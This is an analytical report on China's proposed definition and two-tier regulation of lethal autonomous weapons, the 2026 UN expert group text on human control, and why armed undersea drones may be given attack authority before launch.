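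In paragraph 10, China asks states to classify autonomous weapons into two categories, so it evidently did not intend to create a third. One way to close the gap is to apply paragraph 13 to every autonomous weapon outside the ban. States would then have to modify the warship hunter or do without it, and the rules on "acceptable" weapons would in effect prohibit far more than the ban.

By contrast, Mako's Lieber Institute article says that China's scheme allows autonomy in any weapon that lacks even one of the five characteristics, provided that human involvement is "appropriate". The 2022 paper does not use that word. Its terms are "always under human control" and, in paragraph 15, "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life cycle. Mako's reading of the text is too lenient, because a weapon can have some human involvement and still be impossible to suspend.

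Mako's version is more persuasive as a forecast of what states would do under China's scheme. Mako acknowledges that Chinese delegates repeatedly say "always under human control", but argues that the scheme leaves much room for autonomy in practice. The reason is who would enforce the second tier.

### Distinctions and national measures

For acceptable weapons, China supports "tiered and categorized regulation" but wants each country to choose measures, and how to carry them out, to suit its own circumstances. For international work, it suggests case studies, scenario workshops and exchanges of practice. It also asks countries to train the people who develop and use these weapons, and suggests that states might prioritize writing ethical norms. It proposes no inspections and no shared test of whether an operator can suspend a weapon, so each government would judge its own compliance.

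China was more sceptical of national discretion six years earlier. Its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) argued that national weapons reviews could not resolve the concerns about LAWS because they "vary from state to state" and their findings are not legally binding. The 2022 scheme reserves self-regulation for the weapons that China considers acceptable, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But the 2016 objection applies equally to measures that every state designs for itself.

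China also asks the GGE to distinguish remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons from one another, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and anti-equipment weapons from anti-personnel ones. It says this would help countries, especially developing ones, understand the technology. It does not specify what legal difference the labels would make. Judging by its support for tiers, defensive and anti-equipment weapons would presumably face lighter rules.

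Neither distinction is easy to apply. The same weapon could defend a country's own harbour or blockade another country's, so whether it is "defensive" may depend more on its orders than on its design. The term "anti-equipment" suits an attack on an unattended radar but is less apt for an attack on a destroyer, which has a few hundred people aboard.

### How the wording changed

The 2016 paper contains no list of five characteristics, and China was then more pessimistic about LAWS as a whole. It called their capacity for distinction "doubtful", described them as "incapable of proportionate decisions", and warned that they would make wars cheaper and more frequent. It supported a binding protocol on their use, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons. It also rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague concepts and asked for a strict definition of the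 human role, but did not supply one.

A year later, China argued that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot meet the requirements of IHL, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. This single condition would cover a weapon that is designed to tell ships apart but repeatedly misidentifies them.

China introduced the five characteristics in an April 2018 paper, quoted by Kania (2018) in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It then used them to define LAWS, so a weapon that lacked any one of them was not a LAWS and fell outside the subject of the talks. In 2022 China used almost the same wording to describe only the weapons to be banned, and created the acceptable category for others. It added that this classification should not hamper further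 discussion of the definition of LAWS. The threshold for a ban did not change, but China now acknowledged that weapons below it needed rules.

China's support for a treaty wavered over the same period. Kania notes that the 2018 paper omitted the earlier call for a protocol, but days later the delegation announced that it wanted one banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners present reported that the delegation wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. Human Rights Watch also records that China's proposed treaty would not prohibit their development or production.

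The 2022 paper does not explicitly limit a ban to use, but it again takes the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. That protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not to develop or produce them. A treaty that copied it closely would let laboratories continue work on unacceptable autonomous weapons, subject to the "self-restraint" in research that China also requests.

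The language of human control first appeared between the two versions of the list. In December 2021, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* said that relevant weapons "must be under human control" and that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The August 2022 wording is the strictest in the series, because it requires that human beings be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, not just that efforts be made to ensure this.

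China's later texts are looser. Its May 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General kept the two categories and referred to the five characteristics without listing them. For acceptable weapons, it asked only for "the necessary risk mitigation measures". It did not repeat the requirement for suspension, although it quoted a Chinese initiative on AI governance that calls for AI to remain "always under human control". China also softened its legal assessment, from saying in 2016 that LAWS could not make proportionate decisions to describing "considerable uncertainty" in 2024 about whether existing law was adequate, including whether such weapons could discriminate and make proportionate decisions.

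China's 2024 reply also muddled the categories slightly. Its 2022 categories covered autonomous weapons in general, and lethality was one of the tests for a ban. The 2024 categories covered only *lethal* autonomous weapons, which all meet that test by definition.

In October 2024, China's delegation told the General Assembly that weapons "should remain under human control" and that it wanted a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024). A year later, the delegation wanted one "when the conditions are mature", with agreement on characterisation and scope first, according to the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). It asked that military AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" but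 did not mention human control by name.

Neither 2025 document from China's diplomats on conventional weapons contains the five characteristics. One of them, *Working paper* (2025), mentions two of China's earlier position papers on AI but not the 2022 paper on LAWS. These omissions don't show that China has dropped the definition, because both texts cover conventional arms in general, with a few sentences on AI, and Mako found the cumulative threshold unchanged in China's contributions to the GGE during 2025.

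### Criticism of the definition

Critics charge that China has proposed banning a weapon nobody wants in order to protect the ones it is building. Kania argued in 2018 that such a ban could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise every weapon it didn't cover. A weapon would fall outside the definition if it had a failsafe for shutting it down when it malfunctioned, or if it combined limited human involvement with some ability to tell legitimate targets from others. On the day China's delegation announced its support for a ban, the country's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

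The Chinese military's own definition of an AI weapon supports the criticism. Kania quotes its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which defines an AI weapon as one that can automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". Such a weapon does not kill regardless of target, so China's armed forces could build it without approaching the ban. Mako, writing eight years later, similarly concludes that the threshold leaves out many emerging capabilities, including ones that China is developing, and that some of these could still break IHL by failing to recognise civilians in cluttered surroundings.

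This is good evidence of the definition's effect but weaker evidence of its purpose. Kania also thinks that China's military would be unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons even without a ban, because its commanders prize centralised control. If so, the ban would not constrain China, but it would barely constrain other militaries either. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom rejected proposals for any ban, so China's position was at least formally more restrictive than theirs.

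A two-tier scheme has to leave some weapons outside the ban, or the second tier would have nothing to regulate, but other two-tier proposals do this with fewer conditions. Bulgaria, in the same United Nations collection as China's reply, would prohibit weapons that cannot conform to IHL, and it describes the first tier as those "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Germany used nearly the same words to define LAWS in March 2025, according to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.

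UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, describes the Secretary-General's proposed ban as applying to weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL. A weapon must meet both conditions, just as it must meet all of China's, but it does not have to evolve or be impossible to terminate. The warship hunter with no receiver might escape this ban too if it were accurate enough. The ban would cover an inaccurate one, whereas China's would cover neither.

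A better defence of China's list is that a narrow ban is achievable. The CCW works by consensus, and its protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent. States agreed to the protocol in 1995, before such weapons were in widespread use, partly because it did not ban other military lasers. A ban on only the most extreme autonomous weapons might likewise be easier for a reluctant government to accept, and states could extend it later.

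The analogy is imperfect because the laser protocol depends on one fairly clear feature, a design meant to blind people permanently, while China's list depends on several features that nobody yet knows how to measure. Nobody has shown that the states now blocking treaty negotiations would accept even a narrow ban. Settling for one also carries a risk. According to Varella, Austria warned at the September 2025 session that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage discussion of these weapons for decades.

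The other part of the defence is that weapons outside the ban would still face rules. Kania's criticism predates the acceptable category, and the 2022 paper answers some of it. Under that paper, a failsafe is enough to exempt a weapon from the ban but not to make it acceptable. IHL also binds China whatever happens to its proposal. The further requirements of constant human control and suspension at any time are announced Chinese policy, and would become law only if states wrote them into a treaty. In both 2022 and 2024, China proposed a treaty to prohibit unacceptable weapons and, for the rest, measures to reduce risk.

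Even as policy, the wording gives other governments a commitment to hold China to. In its 2022 paper, China promises that a person can suspend a weapon at any time, a promise missing from the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Other governments could fairly ask Chinese diplomats how China would keep that promise with a weapon that is out of contact for days.

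## The UN expert group's 2026 text and China's part in the talks

In September 2026, the UN Group of Governmental Experts was finishing its text on lethal autonomous weapons systems and had to settle what people must still control once a weapon is on its way. On 1 September, China's delegate asked for several changes, most of which would have given states more freedom with weapons that are out of contact. The group adopted the text by consensus on 4 September, at the end of a three-year mandate, and China joined the consensus.

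France described the text, which is not a treaty, as a compilation of elements that could go into a future instrument, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair circulated a full draft in July, suggested new wording in August and issued a revision on 3 September. Delegates were still working on it the following evening. The chair's deletions changed the paragraph numbers, so the rule on human control moved from paragraph 36 in July to paragraph 35 by 3 September.

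### What counts as LAWS

Paragraph 25 determines which weapons the text covers. According to another United Nations transcript, South Africa read out a version on the session's first day in which a LAWS combines weapons with "functionally integrated technological components" and can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

On the last day, the chair stated for the record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, the test is what a system can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. Delegations had proposed tests based on purpose and function, but the group did not adopt them.

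On this reading, a UUV whose software could complete an attack alone would be a LAWS even on a patrol where an officer approved every shot. The Altius drone would probably count too, whatever its maker's policy on operators is. One advantage of a capability test is that people can apply it without seeing a navy's secret orders, but they would still need to know what the software can do, which photographs of a vehicle on a parade trailer do not show.

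The group also had to decide how to treat the word "lethal". South Korea wanted to add "with lethal force" or a reference to causing death to the main sentence. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting, New Zealand was wary because a particular use of a weapon might only injure people or destroy objects. Panama objected that "lethal" has no legal basis in international humanitarian law. The chair's recorded understanding favours the broad view and includes any system with the relevant capability, so a navy could not easily argue that an anti-ship torpedo is excluded because its target is a ship.

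Since 2022, China has used its five characteristics to identify weapons to ban, not to define which weapons the talks cover. Paragraph 25 is still much broader, because it does not require a weapon to be impossible to stop, to kill regardless of target or to learn beyond its makers' expectations. The GGE's text would cover a torpedo-armed UUV that accepts recall orders, attacks only destroyers and runs frozen software, although the vehicle has none of these traits. China's 2018 definition of LAWS would have excluded such a vehicle from the talks.

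By joining the consensus, China accepted a much broader subject for regulation than it had proposed in 2018, but it did not give up its proposal for a narrow ban. The paragraph allows states to reach a different understanding later, so China could return to its own definition if treaty negotiations ever began.

### Classes of target and specific groups

Two sentences in paragraph 25 address whether a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if a person writes its target list before launch, and so makes some of the decisions in the attack. The chair explained on 4 September how the two sentences fit together.

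A system is still a LAWS if people describe a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to identify, select and attack. The text treats a "specific group of targets" differently. The chair defined this as a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified.

If the UUV outside the strait is ordered to attack any destroyer that enters, its target is a class of ship, so it is a LAWS. It might not be one if it can attack only a specific group that a commander has already identified, such as a flotilla found on satellite imagery. The Pentagon directive draws a very similar line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

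Delegates disagreed about word order. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which it took to mean that a human had determined every target in the group. Panama and Colombia favoured the same order. The chair had deliberately avoided that order because it would treat the members of the group as individual targets. The chair's wording would let a commander pick out a flotilla and leave the software to choose among its ships, while Bangladesh's would require the commander to pick out each ship.

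Ireland raised a more serious objection, that the exception was a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, New Zealand and Nigeria supported this. Germany was still studying the proposal but thought it might meet the concern of delegations that did not want to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch.

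Ireland's point is especially relevant under water. A missile may reach warships minutes after someone identifies them, but a slow undersea vehicle may need days, and merchant ships may have taken their place by then. The understanding that the chair recorded sets no limit on the time between identification and attack. A navy could therefore argue that the text does not cover a vehicle pursuing warships identified a week earlier, although IHL would still apply to the attack.

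### The prohibitions

Paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft contained the prohibitions. The ICRC singled out paragraph 32, which prohibits the use of LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as IHL requires. It regarded this paragraph as a practical form of the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and thought it should be read together with a requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair did not mention paragraph 32 when listing the main changes of 3 September.

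This prohibition has one condition, while China's has five. China's ban would not cover the warship-hunting vehicle that has no receiver, however badly it performed. Paragraph 32 would prohibit using it if its users could not foresee and limit what it would hit. The navy could not lawfully send it into a busy strait, for example, if trials showed that it often mistook ferries for frigates. Its use might be lawful, even though nobody could call it back, if it proved accurate and the navy confined it to an area that merchant ships avoid.

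The chair weakened the July draft in an important way by deleting paragraph 34, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The chair thought changing it to "should" might dilute states' existing obligations, and so left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Human Rights Watch had found a similar gap in China's proposed ban, which would leave states free to develop and produce the weapons.

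The ICRC had wanted the July draft to include more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. A few days later, Austria told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the outcome was well below its expectations. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

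### Control after launch

Almost no one at the talks wanted people to steer a weapon throughout its mission. Even the ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Delegates disagreed about whether someone must still be able to intervene after launch if they change their mind.

Under the chair's August wording, people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with international humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway objected on 1 September that this made it sound as if a decision before activation was enough. Norway said such a decision would sometimes be enough, but that the duty of constant care in the First Additional Protocol requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances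 change.

Pakistan saw a related problem in that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, "whatever capacity" the commander had to constrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The commander of a submerged UUV could have taken great care in deciding to attack and still have no capacity to constrain the weapon.

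Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgment for as long as the system is operating. Three delegations gave reasons for resisting this, or for reading it narrowly:

- Singapore called it impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive in seconds and an operator has no time to intervene. It also thought that constant human control contradicted the idea of autonomy.
- Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. It added that the onboard intelligence of a LAWS could abort the attack itself at any point in an authorised operation.
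- Israel said that people can exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without supervising it continuously.

Norway replied to Singapore that Ireland's wording did not require constant direct control. If the law requires a judgment at a particular moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. Norway's reply addresses the air-defence example better than the undersea one. An air-defence crew has no time to make a new judgment, but a headquarters ashore might have several days to learn that a hospital ship was heading for a UUV's patrol area and still be unable to contact the vehicle.

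Finland's argument about onboard software is also only partly reassuring. Software can abort an attack when its sensors detect something its designers anticipated, but it cannot respond to a ceasefire if the weapon has not received a message about it.

After these exchanges the chair rewrote the paragraph. Presenting the adopted report at the preparatory meeting, the chair said it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and measures for exercising them. Another provision requires that people can understand how a LAWS will be used and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. An earlier version obliged states to ensure this understanding, but the chair softened it on 3 September because understanding is difficult to guarantee.

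### What China asked for

China wrote none of the five numbered working papers that UNODA (2026) lists for the year's two sessions, so its speech on 1 September is the best guide to its views on the details. The transcript is rough, with "loss" for "LAWS" in places and "prevention" where the delegate probably meant "precaution", but most of the speech is clear enough.

The delegate called human control the core of the provision and described human judgment as part of that control. China was willing to restore the phrase "human judgment and control", as African states, Pakistan and Mexico wanted. The group instead adopted "control and human judgment", the order that Israel and the United Kingdom preferred.

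China also wanted to keep the clarification that human control need not be constant, arguing that battlefields vary. Under the 2022 working paper, an acceptable weapon is "always under human control". The two statements can both hold if a weapon can be under control while nobody is directing it, for instance because it cannot leave an area a commander has chosen. In Norway's account of the draft, the clarification concerned constant *direct* control, which supports this reading, but the transcript of China's remarks does not include the word "direct".

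The delegate then turned to the measures for human control. The chair had suggested limits on the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration and the geographical scope. China wanted to keep the wording on types of targets but called the wording on scale, duration and geography "quite limiting". It argued that an attack's legality depends on whether the attack satisfies principles such as distinction, and that forces can satisfy these principles in different ways in different battles.

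China did not want the text to list geofences or time limits, though it did not say that it opposed them. Leaving them out would still have mattered considerably for a UUV, because the recognised measures would still have included a list of permitted ship types but no limits on where and for how long the vehicle may hunt. The ICRC replied that the draft was already flexible. The draft set no maximum area or duration, and required only that a user be able to impose such limits.

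Under another measure in the draft, a weapon's mission could change after activation only if a human made or authorised the change. China feared that this would amount to constant human control over the whole process. In the transcript, its delegate also complains that the draft excluded "reliable authorization of humans to" LAWS. This probably means that people should be able to authorise some changes beforehand, so that a weapon could adapt without further approval. That would be close to delegation before launch, but the sentence is too garbled to prove that China was defending the practice. Israel raised a similar concern more clearly, saying that lawful updates may occur within limits that people have already set.

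China departed most clearly from its 2022 paper at the end of the speech. It noted that some small LAWS deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, then read out its own wording in English: "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". In 2022 China had said that a weapon was acceptable only if humans could suspend it at any time. Under the 2026 wording, a developer could decide that a weapon needs no deactivation or self-destruction capability, or could rely on a self-destruct timer that no person can trigger.

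China could have used this negotiation to press for suspension by a human at any time, but its delegate asked for something weaker. That request is better evidence of what China would accept in a treaty than general statements about human control. However, the delegate did not withdraw the 2022 commitment, and governments often ask for looser wording in an international text than they use at home.

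China also defended national discretion. It objected to the word "responsible" as subjective. It then dropped the objection, but said that countries understand responsibility differently and that legal obligations are "internal affairs" for which there can be no uniform standard. Russia took a similar position at the preparatory meeting.

Two days after China's speech, the chair described the revisions to the control measures as mostly stylistic, so China had apparently not got the limits on time and area removed by then. China still joined the consensus the next day, and at the preparatory meeting it welcomed the report and praised the chair.

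### Türkiye's reading

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control. It also said that the provision on changes to a mission does not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". This interpretation would suit any navy planning to use armed UUVs out of contact with their operators.

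Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection could include firing at a ship that approaches the vehicle. If a person can authorise that in advance, the same reasoning would seem to cover an attack on a listed class of warship. Türkiye did not go that far, and its statement does not bind anyone else. The chair agreed to include the statement in the record but did not endorse it.

Türkiye also limited the text's legal effect, saying that "must" in the prohibitions and elsewhere reflects only obligations that each state already has, and that "control and human judgment" creates no standard beyond existing IHL. Türkiye is not a party to the First Additional Protocol, so it did not want its agreement to imply that the treaty's rules bind it. China is a party and could not make that argument, but the consensus does not make the text a treaty obligation for China either.

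### The Review Conference and the Shenzhen understanding

The GGE asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. These recommendations were more cautious than UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 of 2025, which had called on the treaty's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

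At the preparatory meeting, Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China said it expected the conference to reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus-based negotiations, which did not commit it to either position.

The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. China was not among the seven. The parties instead agreed to a two-year mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny attributes the push's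 failure to Russian objections, while JURIST attributes it to American and Russian opposition.

The result meets China's request for a mandate that everyone could accept, but a treaty mandate would also have met that request if Russia and the United States had agreed. China's position is therefore difficult to test, because China can support a binding ban in principle without having to negotiate one while other states object. The consensus rule also gives China a veto over the next text, including any limits on area and duration like those it resisted in September.

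China has also discussed the human role directly with the United States. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI. His account is American, so it is weak evidence of what China believes it accepted.

The word "major" limits the understanding considerably. Starting a war is plainly a major decision, and so is sinking a destroyer. But a navy could say that the major decision was a human's order to send an armed UUV to the strait, and that the shot six days later carried out that order. Unless the two governments specify which decisions count as major and when a person must make them, the understanding would not prevent either government from giving a vehicle, before it sails, the authority to attack.

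## Why authority to attack may be given before launch

A navy might authorise an attack before a vehicle sails because it will be unable to contact the vehicle later, or because it prefers not to. Naval News argued that people cannot realistically control a torpedo-armed UUV, so the decision to fire "has to be automated". Physics supports part of that argument, but Naval News did not distinguish between the two reasons.

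### Why a submerged vehicle is hard to reach

Radio at the frequencies most communications use penetrates only a few centimetres of seawater, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026). Light can carry a lot of data, but it fades quickly and the sender and receiver must stay aligned. Beyond a few tens of metres, vehicles mostly communicate by sound. Satellite navigation does not work under water, so most uncrewed undersea vehicles need some autonomy to navigate, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

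Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, some 200,000 times slower than radio in air. It carries a few kilobits of data a second at long range and tens of kilobits at moderate range. In shallow water, the signal also bounces off the surface and seabed, and *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) explains that the echoes can arrive over more than 100 milliseconds. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) describes "impressive progress" in acoustic communication over recent decades. Better modems can carry more data and reduce the errors echoes cause, but they cannot make sound travel faster.

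Communicating can also reveal the vehicle. An enemy may hear its acoustic signals, and if it surfaces, radar may pick up its mast and receivers may detect its transmissions. CSET considered surfacing a weak point of China's undersea gliders, which must surface to send data ashore. Crewed submarines face the same problem and may leave their patrol stations to communicate from a safe distance, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. In CSBA's *Underwater Bloodhounds*, the retired submariner Bryan Clark called underwater data links "a relatively mature technology" but said the hard part was building one that carries a lot of data and is difficult to detect.

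### Four contact conditions

A vehicle on a mission can be in one of four contact conditions:

- **Continuous:** people and the vehicle can exchange messages at any time, for example through a cable, a nearby ship or an antenna above the water.
- **At intervals:** they exchange messages at set times or places and are out of contact in between.
- **Receive-only:** people can send messages to the vehicle, but it cannot reply, or has orders not to.
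- **None:** no message can pass in either direction.

Submariners are familiar with the receive-only condition. Very-low-frequency radio can reach a submarine at a shallow depth, but it carries only short messages. The submarine cannot reply the same way because the transmitter needs an enormous antenna, so headquarters does not learn whether the message arrived. A UUV would need a suitable receiver, and China's AJX002 may lack one because its antenna appears to work only at the surface.

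One vehicle can pass through all four conditions on a single voyage. It might be in continuous contact as it leaves port, surface for messages on the way, and have no contact once it reaches an enemy coast. The period without contact could be long. Tärnholm and Liwång (2022) analysed the ethics and law of undersea vehicles that can operate for weeks without human interaction, using one armed and one unarmed example.

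### What the delay does to a decision

Suppose a UUV detects a ship and sends a sound signal asking an officer 45 km away for permission to attack. If the signal gets through, the question takes 30 seconds to arrive and the answer takes another 30. In that minute, a ship sailing at 15 knots moves about 460 metres.

That delay rules out steering the vehicle by hand. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) notes that it complicates closed-loop control, in which an operator or a computer keeps correcting a machine based on what it has just done. An operator could still approve an attack, because the vehicle can keep tracking the ship while it waits, and 460 metres is a small distance for a homing torpedo to make up.

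The low data rate is a more serious problem. At two kilobits a second, a one-megabyte sonar recording would take about 67 minutes to send, and the ship would cover nearly 17 nautical miles in that time. A hundred-character message would take less than half a second, plus the signal's travel time. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* recommends sending the most relevant information instead of the most data. For an armed UUV, that might mean sending only the words "destroyer, 90% confidence". The officer could still refuse permission, perhaps because no enemy destroyer was supposed to be in the area. But without the recording, the officer could not check whether the software had identified the ship correctly.

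As a second illustration, suppose a UUV communicates every 12 hours and detects the same ship just after one contact. At 15 knots, the ship can travel 180 nautical miles before the next. If ships appear at random times, the UUV waits an average of six hours, in which the ship can travel 90 nautical miles. A vehicle like the UUV300CB, which has a top speed of 12 knots, would struggle to follow.

But people set the 12-hour schedule, and they could let the vehicle surface early to report a ship. If surfacing, reporting the ship and receiving an answer took half an hour, the ship would travel only 7.5 nautical miles in that time and might still be within torpedo range.

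### Which steps a person can control

An attack mission has five steps: transit to the patrol area, search for targets, classification of what the vehicle finds, permission to attack, and the attack itself, which includes choosing a firing position and releasing the weapon. The table shows what a person can do at each step.

| Contact | Transit | Search | Classification | Permission | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
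| Continuous | Change the route | Direct the search | Check the software's result, if the link carries enough data | Approve each target | Order or stop the launch |
| At intervals | Change the route at each contact | Move the search area at each contact | Check detections that the vehicle has stored | Approve a target that will still be within reach | Order a launch during a contact; otherwise none |
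| Receive-only | Send a new route | Send a new search area | None | Grant or withdraw general permission, or name a target that other sensors have found | None, unless a stop order arrives in time |
| None | None | None | None | None beyond conditions set earlier | None |

If a UUV can receive messages but not send them, headquarters might learn from a satellite that a particular destroyer has left port and broadcast permission to attack it. A person would have chosen the ship, but nobody could check that the ship the UUV later found was the right one.

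Even with continuous contact, human control may end when the weapon leaves the tube. Ritchey, a US submarine officer, notes that torpedoes often run without a live link to the vessel that fired them. But a torpedo's run is short and the crew has usually just assessed the target, whereas a UUV may patrol for days between the last human decision and the attack.

A navy can shorten the gap between permission and attack without staying in constant contact with the vehicle. Suppose a UUV sails with its weapons locked, and headquarters unlocks them when it surfaces on the fifth day. If it attacks on the sixth day, the permission is a day old instead of nearly a week old. The vehicle needed further approval after it sailed, so this is no longer delegation before launch, but nobody has approved the specific target.

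### What the commander knows at launch

Before the vehicle sails, its commander can know whether the country is at war, what the rules of engagement allow, where friendly submarines plan to patrol and how much merchant traffic to expect. Test results should show how reliably the software recognises different ships. Much of this information may be wrong by the time of an attack.

UNIDIR notes that during a long mission a government's political aims or military strategy may change, or the conflict may end. A commander who has lost contact also cannot tell whether the vehicle still works properly or whether an enemy has interfered with it. The stored ship noises can become outdated too, because a ship's acoustic signature changes as parts wear out or a shipyard refits it, and new vessels may enter service faster than analysts can catalogue them. Naval News warned that an armed UUV might attack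 its own side. A commander who knew every friendly submarine's planned route at launch may have no way to tell the vehicle that a submarine has since changed course.

Information that stays accurate is also useful. An enemy destroyer will normally remain a lawful target until the war ends, but an estimate of how many fishing boats will be near it could be out of date within hours.

Meanwhile, the vehicle's sonar may have recorded the target's bearing, speed and propeller noise, which the commander does not have. If the vehicle and the commander could communicate, someone could consider both sets of facts together. Otherwise, the attack depends on current information about the target and old information about almost everything else.

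### Is delegation necessary?

A navy has to give the vehicle authority to attack before launch only if it wants all three of the following: for the vehicle to stay hidden, to operate far from friendly forces, and to attack before its next contact with operators. If the navy gives up any one of these, a person can approve the attack. The navy could also use the vehicle only as a sensor and have something else carry out the attack.

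The vehicle could surface, raise an antenna, report what it has found and wait for approval to attack. This would expose it while an enemy ship is nearby, and that ship may have radar and weapons. The ship might sink the vehicle or turn away, and in wartime the enemy might also jam the satellite link. But Chinese naval researchers do not rule out surfacing, since two of the three missions that Ma and colleagues sketch allow for it. A vehicle could also stay submerged and release a small radio buoy, although the buoy might attract attention.

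**Holding fire until contact** with an operator needs no new equipment and does not force the vehicle to surface near its target, but the vehicle would miss opportunities to attack. In the 12-hour illustration, most passing warships would get away. An enemy could also disarm the vehicle by blocking communications, which gives a navy a reason to reject this rule even if contact is normally good. The Pentagon's rule for semi-autonomous weapons is less strict because it allows an operator to select the target before launch.

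**The vehicle could serve only as a sensor.** In one arrangement Clark described to CSBA, a UUV sends out sonar pulses and a crewed submarine listens for the echoes. The pulses may reveal the UUV, but the submarine can stay quiet, and its crew can decide whether to fire. However, the submarine or another armed vessel or aircraft must be close enough to attack. That would give up one of the advantages that attract Ma and colleagues, the ability to attack in waters that are hard for crewed vessels to reach.

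Keeping a crewed vessel near a UUV allows quick communication by sound. At 5 km, a question and its answer take less than seven seconds to travel. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy submariners, expect operators to control UUVs closely when they are near their mother submarine and to receive occasional status reports from those farther away. They assume that using weapons will continue to require a person in the loop.

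Their model gives some idea of how many people it takes to control UUVs. With one crew controlling each UUV, four crews and eight vehicles could scan 240 miles a day. When each crew could supervise three vehicles, they could scan 659 miles. The model covered only searching, not attacking, and the three-to-one ratio was an assumption, but the result shows why a navy short of submariners would want less supervision. Extra operators also need bunks and food, and a submarine has little room for either.

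The larger drawback is that people return to the dangerous waters the UUV was meant to keep them out of. If the enemy sinks their vessel, they also lose control of the vehicles. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises this problem for surface drones, after the US Navy sent one to sea with a carrier strike group for the first time in October 2026. The large motherships China is building could reduce the distance to its UUVs but would be much easier to find than a submarine.

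### Physical limits and tactical choices

A navy cannot quickly exchange detailed messages with a UUV that is deep under water and far from any friendly receiver. But the navy chooses whether to keep the vehicle there and whether to let it fire while it is there, so this limit does not mean that people cannot control these vehicles.

UNIDIR similarly distinguishes between whether communication is possible and whether it is desirable. A vehicle that stays silent is harder to find, jam or take over, but commanders cannot update its orders, monitor its condition or know where it is. UNIDIR therefore concludes that the greatest strategic advantage of these weapons may also be the greatest cause for concern.

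A UUV that navigates by itself can still need permission to release a torpedo, so Naval News is too quick to infer automated firing from vehicle autonomy. The National Academies' *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) recommended more autonomy as one way around poor underwater communications, since a vehicle that does more for itself needs fewer messages. That is good engineering advice for steering and processing data, but it does not settle who should authorise an attack.

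Delegating the authority to attack before launch is necessary for some missions that a navy at war might want to carry out, though this does not make it necessary for armed UUVs in general. In heavily defended waters, a vehicle that surfaces may not survive, and there may be no friendly submarine within hundreds of kilometres. If its targets also pass quickly, every alternative to delegation might fail. The navy would then have to delegate or not send an armed vehicle, which could mean giving up the mission.

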